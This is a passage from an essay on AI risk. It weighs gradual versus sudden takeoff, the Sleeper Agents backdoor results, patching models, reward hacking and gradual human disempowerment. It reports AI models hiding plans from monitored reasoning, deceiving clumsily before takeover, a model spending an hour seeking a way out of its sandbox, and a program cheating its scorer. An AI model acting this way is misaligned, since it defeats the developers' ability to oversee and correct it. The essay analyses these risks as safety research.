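People have dealt before with products that behave differently when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers can similarly monitor what models do in real use, including the reasoning they write before they act. But MIRI warns that rejecting models with dangerous thoughts during training may drive those thoughts "underground". A model trained not to write down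 a bad plan could still have the plan, and the developer would no longer see it in the model's reasoning.

If takeoff is gradual, Hanson has a good reply to his critics. In a comment on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a 2023 criticism of his views, he argues that an AI's superintelligence can't explain why its owners missed its early growth. An AI that hides its faults badly should come before one that hides them well. He adds that firms watch their revenue closely and would investigate if unhappy customers began to leave.

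Another commenter answers that companies sell software full of bugs anyway, and that a misaligned AI would have no reason to reduce revenue before it tried to take over. This objection is a serious problem for Hanson's example, but less of one for his general point. Gradual progress would probably give people a period when AIs deceive clumsily, and people could learn from it. They might still waste that chance, as OpenAI did with the warning signs of May 2026. MIRI worries that observers will see clumsy attempts and conclude that the behaviour isn't dangerous.

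### Can developers patch a trained model?

Developers usually can't trace a neural network's fault to particular weights, so they train the model on examples of better behaviour. They have to hope that the improvement extends to situations the examples didn't cover.

MIRI thinks such training mostly changes a model's surface behaviour. It also argues that the network has no separate part for bad behaviour that developers could remove, because the same abilities make a system useful and dangerous. For example, OpenAI's long-horizon model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, and a model needs the same kind of persistence to solve hard problems that take days.

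In the "Sleeper Agents" experiment, hidden behaviour that the researchers had planted on purpose survived standard safety training. This is worrying, although a fault that arises by accident might be easier to remove.

News coverage of a chatbot's faults can even lead later models to repeat them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this happened with Microsoft's "Sydney" chatbot. Users posted their conversations with Sydney online, journalists wrote about them, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, now easily fall into Sydney-like behaviour after a few lines of prompting, so AI companies usually have to train it out of their products. The harm is small, but ordinary software bugs don't spread to competitors' products through news coverage.

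Cruder repairs are possible. Researchers can train a model on a task, record how its weights change, and then subtract that change from the original model to make it worse at the task. This could weaken a dangerous skill, though it may not weaken it enough. Developers can also fix the software around the model, such as its monitors and access permissions, without changing the weights. OpenAI combined this with retraining when it repaired its long-horizon model. If everything else fails, a company can go back to an older model, as long as it still controls the servers.

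### Does AI training have an adversary?

Quintin Pope (2023) argues in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that computer security is a poor guide to aligning AI. A defence that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers learn to avoid it. But a training algorithm doesn't adapt to defeat a method that produces an AI with good values 99 percent of the time, so Pope regards such a method as very close to a full solution.

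He also points out that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a security system. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a transformer usually does little harm, but swapping two steps in a cryptographic protocol can make it useless. He jokes about a parenting book based on the security mindset that would explain how to *prove* your children will have exactly the goals you intend.

Pope accepts that adversaries appear later. Users try to jailbreak models, and a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. He wants developers to avoid creating one because he doubts anyone could build defences that would withstand every hostile intelligence.

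This is a convincing objection to demanding a perfect record from every training method. But training can turn up weaknesses even when nobody is looking for them. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list of AI failures includes a 1982 program that was designed to make discoveries but found a way to cheat. If the scoring program used in reinforcement learning has a flaw, training may reinforce attempts that exploit it. Once the developer fixes that flaw, the next model may learn to exploit another, which can look to the developer much like an attacker adapting.

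The remaining 1 percent also matters if developers train many models. With 50 independent attempts, there would be about a 39 percent chance that at least one went wrong. That might be survivable in a gradual takeoff, provided someone identified the faulty model.

### How could people lose control without an incident?

Kulveit and colleagues describe the danger of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government because AI becomes a cheaper or better replacement for them almost everywhere. This requires no sudden jump in ability or plot by the machines, and it could happen even if every AI system did what its users asked.

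At present, people influence these systems through deliberate choices, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and also because the systems can't run without them. Workers have received around 60 percent of American GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, so an economy that failed most people would also lose its workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

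Governments also depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. States that get most of their revenue from oil need their citizens less and tend to respond to them less. The same could happen to a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies and used AI for its police and army. Ideologies have depended on people too, because those that destroyed their followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems spread ideas to one another, such an ideology might survive without human followers.

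It would be hard to say when this process had gone wrong. A company might let AI choose its suppliers because its competitors already do, and a minister might ask AI to draft a law because it writes a better draft. The early effects might even be pleasant. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation begins, then collapse before it is complete. If the economy grew 20-fold while the workers' share fell from 60 to 6 percent, their total pay would still double. Most people might then feel that things were going well while they lost nearly all of their economic power.

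A fix can also move the problem somewhere else. If AI took most jobs, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend for their living on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP, the share of major business decisions made mainly by AI, and how much popular culture people still create. But they say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the gradual loss of human influence.

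Repairing the AI models wouldn't be enough here. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work would have to happen "downstream", by managing how AI enters society and making sure people's basic needs are met. This is adaptation in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, but without a clear incident to prompt it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would put up with all this. He criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes things worse, so that society slides towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition, which he considers historically implausible. People also act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make customers withdraw their money and cause the failure, and the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause political conflict before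 the AI exists.

Jedlička is probably right that people would resist. In 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies were already asking for ways to control the pace of automated AI development. But opposition doesn't always lead to a good solution, and he expects social reactions to cause sudden and unpredictable changes. Opposition also gets weaker as people become less necessary, since a strike works only while the employer still needs its workers. The best time to act is therefore early, even though the evidence is weakest then.

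This is also a problem for Hanson's comparison with organisations. Courts, markets and elections restrain companies today, but people run these institutions and could gradually hand much of that work to AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, the handover would take decades, but it could still happen. Hanson might not object strongly, since he says that every generation slowly loses control of the world to the next and can usually save enough for a comfortable retirement.

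### How early should the work begin?

The computer engineer Wei Dai doubts that people could count on such a retirement. His *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, drafted in 2017 as a reply to Hanson, gives four reasons to work on alignment early that don't depend on a local takeoff:

- Property rights may not survive if AI systems become much more capable than people, so savings would be poor protection.
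- Alignment probably makes AI more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level systems aren't aligned, safer ones may never catch up in the market.
- AI's share of the economy could grow slowly by the standards of AI systems but quickly by human ones, leaving little time to solve the problem.
- A superintelligent AI could be extremely good at propaganda. Dai doesn't know how he would protect his own mind without an equally capable AI on his side.

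Hanson replied in the comments that solving problems mostly takes resources, not time. If people save their money until clear warning signs appear, they can spend more of it on a problem they understand better. He also said that AI able to replace human workers wasn't remotely close, and that he would happily bet against a forecast giving it a 35 percent chance within 20 years.

Other commenters doubted that money could replace time so easily. One suggested that fifty Einsteins wouldn't have discovered general relativity fifty times as fast. Another guessed that a software team's output grows with the logarithm of its size, so going from 10 programmers to 1,000 would only triple it. Separate teams might do better if the problem needed a single breakthrough and each team had an independent chance of finding it. But Dai thinks some of the safest approaches to alignment depend on philosophical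 questions that could take a century to answer.

Alignment work probably includes both kinds of problem. A company can quickly hire more people to test a model or fix a sandbox, but it can't quickly produce experienced researchers. AI might eventually do much of this research, which would make waiting more attractive, but developers would have to trust it to work on its own successors. Dai's case for starting early seems stronger than Hanson's case for waiting, especially now that researchers have real systems to study.

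### Would an explosion make much difference?

In November 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith argued that people spend too much time debating whether there will be an intelligence explosion. He expects AI to become superhuman in most areas within a fairly small number of years even at the present rate of progress. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that the best mathematicians had been unable to solve, yet nobody counts that as an explosion.

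Smith also thinks that if an explosion is possible, people can do little about it. Halving the pace of progress might delay it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037, and alignment research would fall behind once the explosion began. He doesn't believe governments could stop AI progress completely.

He points out that gradual progress can still have sudden effects. A technology may have little effect until it is good enough to be worth using for some job, and then change that job very quickly. He gives electrification as an example. Something similar may have happened with the old flaws in PHP, which several teams reportedly found at almost the same time. A general index of AI ability could rise smoothly throughout such a change, so a developer watching only the index would have little warning.

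But Smith is too quick to dismiss a delay of a few years. Two years is enough for about twelve 60-day repair cycles, or perhaps one important law. The speed of progress also affects whether a repair is still useful when it is finished. The debate about an explosion therefore matters a lot to anyone who has to repair a monitor or a sandbox. It matters less for gradual disempowerment, where slower progress helps only if people use the extra time to keep some control before AI can replace them.
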